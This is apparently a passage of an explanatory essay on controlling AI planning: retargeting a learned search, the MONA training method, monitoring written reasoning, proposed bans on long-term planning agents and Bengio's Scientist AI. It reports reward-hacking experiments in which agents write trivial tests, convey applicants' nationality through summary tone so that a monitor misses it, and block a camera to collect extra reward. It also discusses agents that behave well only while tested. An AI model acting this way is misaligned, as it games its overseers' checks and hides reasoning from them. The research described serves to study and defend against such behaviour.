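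1. Find the network's concept of the desired goal.
2. Find its search process.
3. Connect the search to that concept, so that the network plans for the desired goal.

This would solve the inner alignment problem, in which a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Someone would still have to choose a good goal, as in LeCun's design. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He also noted that a network with no such search may not be very dangerous. This resembles Byrnes's hunch, except that the planner Wentworth had in mind is learned.

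In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people care about will contain a search of this kind, because search is inefficient. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the outcome would depend mostly on which plans it generated. If its way of generating plans suits the old goal, a new goal may not help much. Another commenter imagined redirecting the chess engine Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible. Its shortcuts for judging positions are designed for winning, so they would be little help.

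Wentworth replied that a general search can produce new shortcuts for new goals. In a maze, for instance, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a guide to any destination. Another commenter argued that very specialised systems would not be AGI, and so would not pose most of the risk.

Shah also preferred methods that still work when researchers understand a network only partly. A tool that detects when an AI is thinking about making pathogens could provide a useful warning, even if it can't locate the AI's goal. Redirecting the search would require a much more complete understanding.

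The Sokoban experiments support only part of Wentworth's proposal. Researchers found and changed a learned plan, which sent the agent or a box along a different route but did not give the agent a new goal.

Researchers might be able to redirect the network by making it represent a target on a different square, since it builds paths backwards from the targets. But its search is specialised for moving things around a Sokoban board, which is closer to what Shah expected than to a general-purpose search. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their explanation of even this small network as partial.

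### Limiting the horizon of training

Developers can also change which plans they reward in training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses mainly on multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a reward that a later action collects. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but this fails if the agent's strategy is too sophisticated for them to recognise.

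Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here rᵢ is the reward for the present step and γ, usually just below 1, is the discount on later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces this sum with:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

The overseer's approval, A, is a judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long projects, but only through steps whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. An early step that secretly prepares a hack gets no reward if the hack later succeeds.

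Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The code earned reward for passing the tests and lost some for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

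In the second environment, the same type of model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that the "right" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Decisions based on the applicant's finances were right only 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

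MONA reached roughly this limit, and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinarily trained agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score hardly changed. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either case.

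The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The designers wanted it to push in just one box, and the episode ended when the camera saw this happen. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An intended solution that took 6 steps would earn 0.94 points, while a hack that took 15 would earn 1.85. The researchers calculated the best behaviour for different horizons. The hack became more common as the horizon grew, and it did not appear with MONA's single-step horizon. They found the same contrast when they trained a neural network on the task, and MONA also removed the hack from a network that had initially used it every time.

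### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder but that later proved brilliant. An overseer who had to approve the move in advance would probably have rejected it. MONA can still do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. But they expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and they did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

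The approval also must not depend on actual results. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would complete the loan decision, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and the hack returned. This is a problem for developers because real results are often the cheapest and most accurate feedback they have.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers can make the steps shorter, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in one step, which is enough to plan in.

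MONA therefore restricts which behaviour training rewards, but not the agent's ability to plan. A model might already have learned to plan from human text, and might pursue a long-term aim for reasons unrelated to the reward. The tests with language models had only two steps, so it is unknown how well MONA would work for agents that take thousands.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Written reasoning is the easiest place to look for a long scheme, since much of the scheme would have to pass through it. This check failed in the loan experiment, where the agent's summaries looked innocent to a monitor that read every word but still carried the information the monitor was meant to catch.

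The reward for correct decisions was apparently enough to teach the agent to hide the information, even without the penalty for mentioning nationality. In one run, the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suspected that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary long-horizon training unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning.

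In 2026, developers still found written reasoning informative, as OpenAI did when it reviewed earlier runs after the Hugging Face attack. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to particular models and to the deception that reviewers found. Developers generally regard readable reasoning as useful but possible to lose. They could lose it, for example, by training models to produce reasoning that looks good, and they would lose it by adopting designs that carry out long chains of reasoning in activations without writing text.

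### Restricting long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They defined such an agent roughly as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period.

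They did not think safety tests could replace such a ban. A highly capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, which would make the result uninformative. A test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape human control would be dangerous.

Whether this definition covers learned planners depends on the word "designed". Read narrowly, the definition covers a program with tree search but not a network that learned to plan without anyone intending it. That would exclude much of what worried Cohen and colleagues, whose main example was reinforcement learning over long horizons. Read broadly, it covers any agent trained to achieve a goal over a long period, whether or not its developers wrote a planner. Regulators could then examine the rewards and the length of the training tasks, which are easier to check than a network's internal computations.

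Even the broader reading could miss a model that learned to plan from human text, or one that trained on short tasks and then applied the same methods to much longer ones. Someone could also put a model that falls outside the definition into a loop with a long-term goal. Controls on resources would help here if they covered powerful pretrained models. The broader reading would also wrongly include an agent that had learned only good habits from its long training. This mistake may be acceptable to a regulator, because nobody can yet reliably tell such an agent from one that plans.

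### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues later proposed an alternative to agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so the system could give the probability of an answer instead of relying on a single theory.

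A Scientist AI could help with research or act as a guardrail for a separate agent. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This would work the same way for built-in and learned planners, because the Scientist AI evaluates the proposed action, not the method that produced it. But people would still have to define harm, and the Scientist AI would have to recognise an action that is harmless alone but prepares a later attack.

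The system would predict consequences, as a planner does, but it would not use its predictions to pursue goals of its own. Keeping it that way may be difficult. Anyone with access could build a loop that queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries out that action. Training might also produce unintended planning inside it, so Bengio and his colleagues want to reward it for accurate answers and never for the effects of those answers on the world.

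In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. Scientist AI remains a research programme, and companies can't yet use it to supervise their agents.
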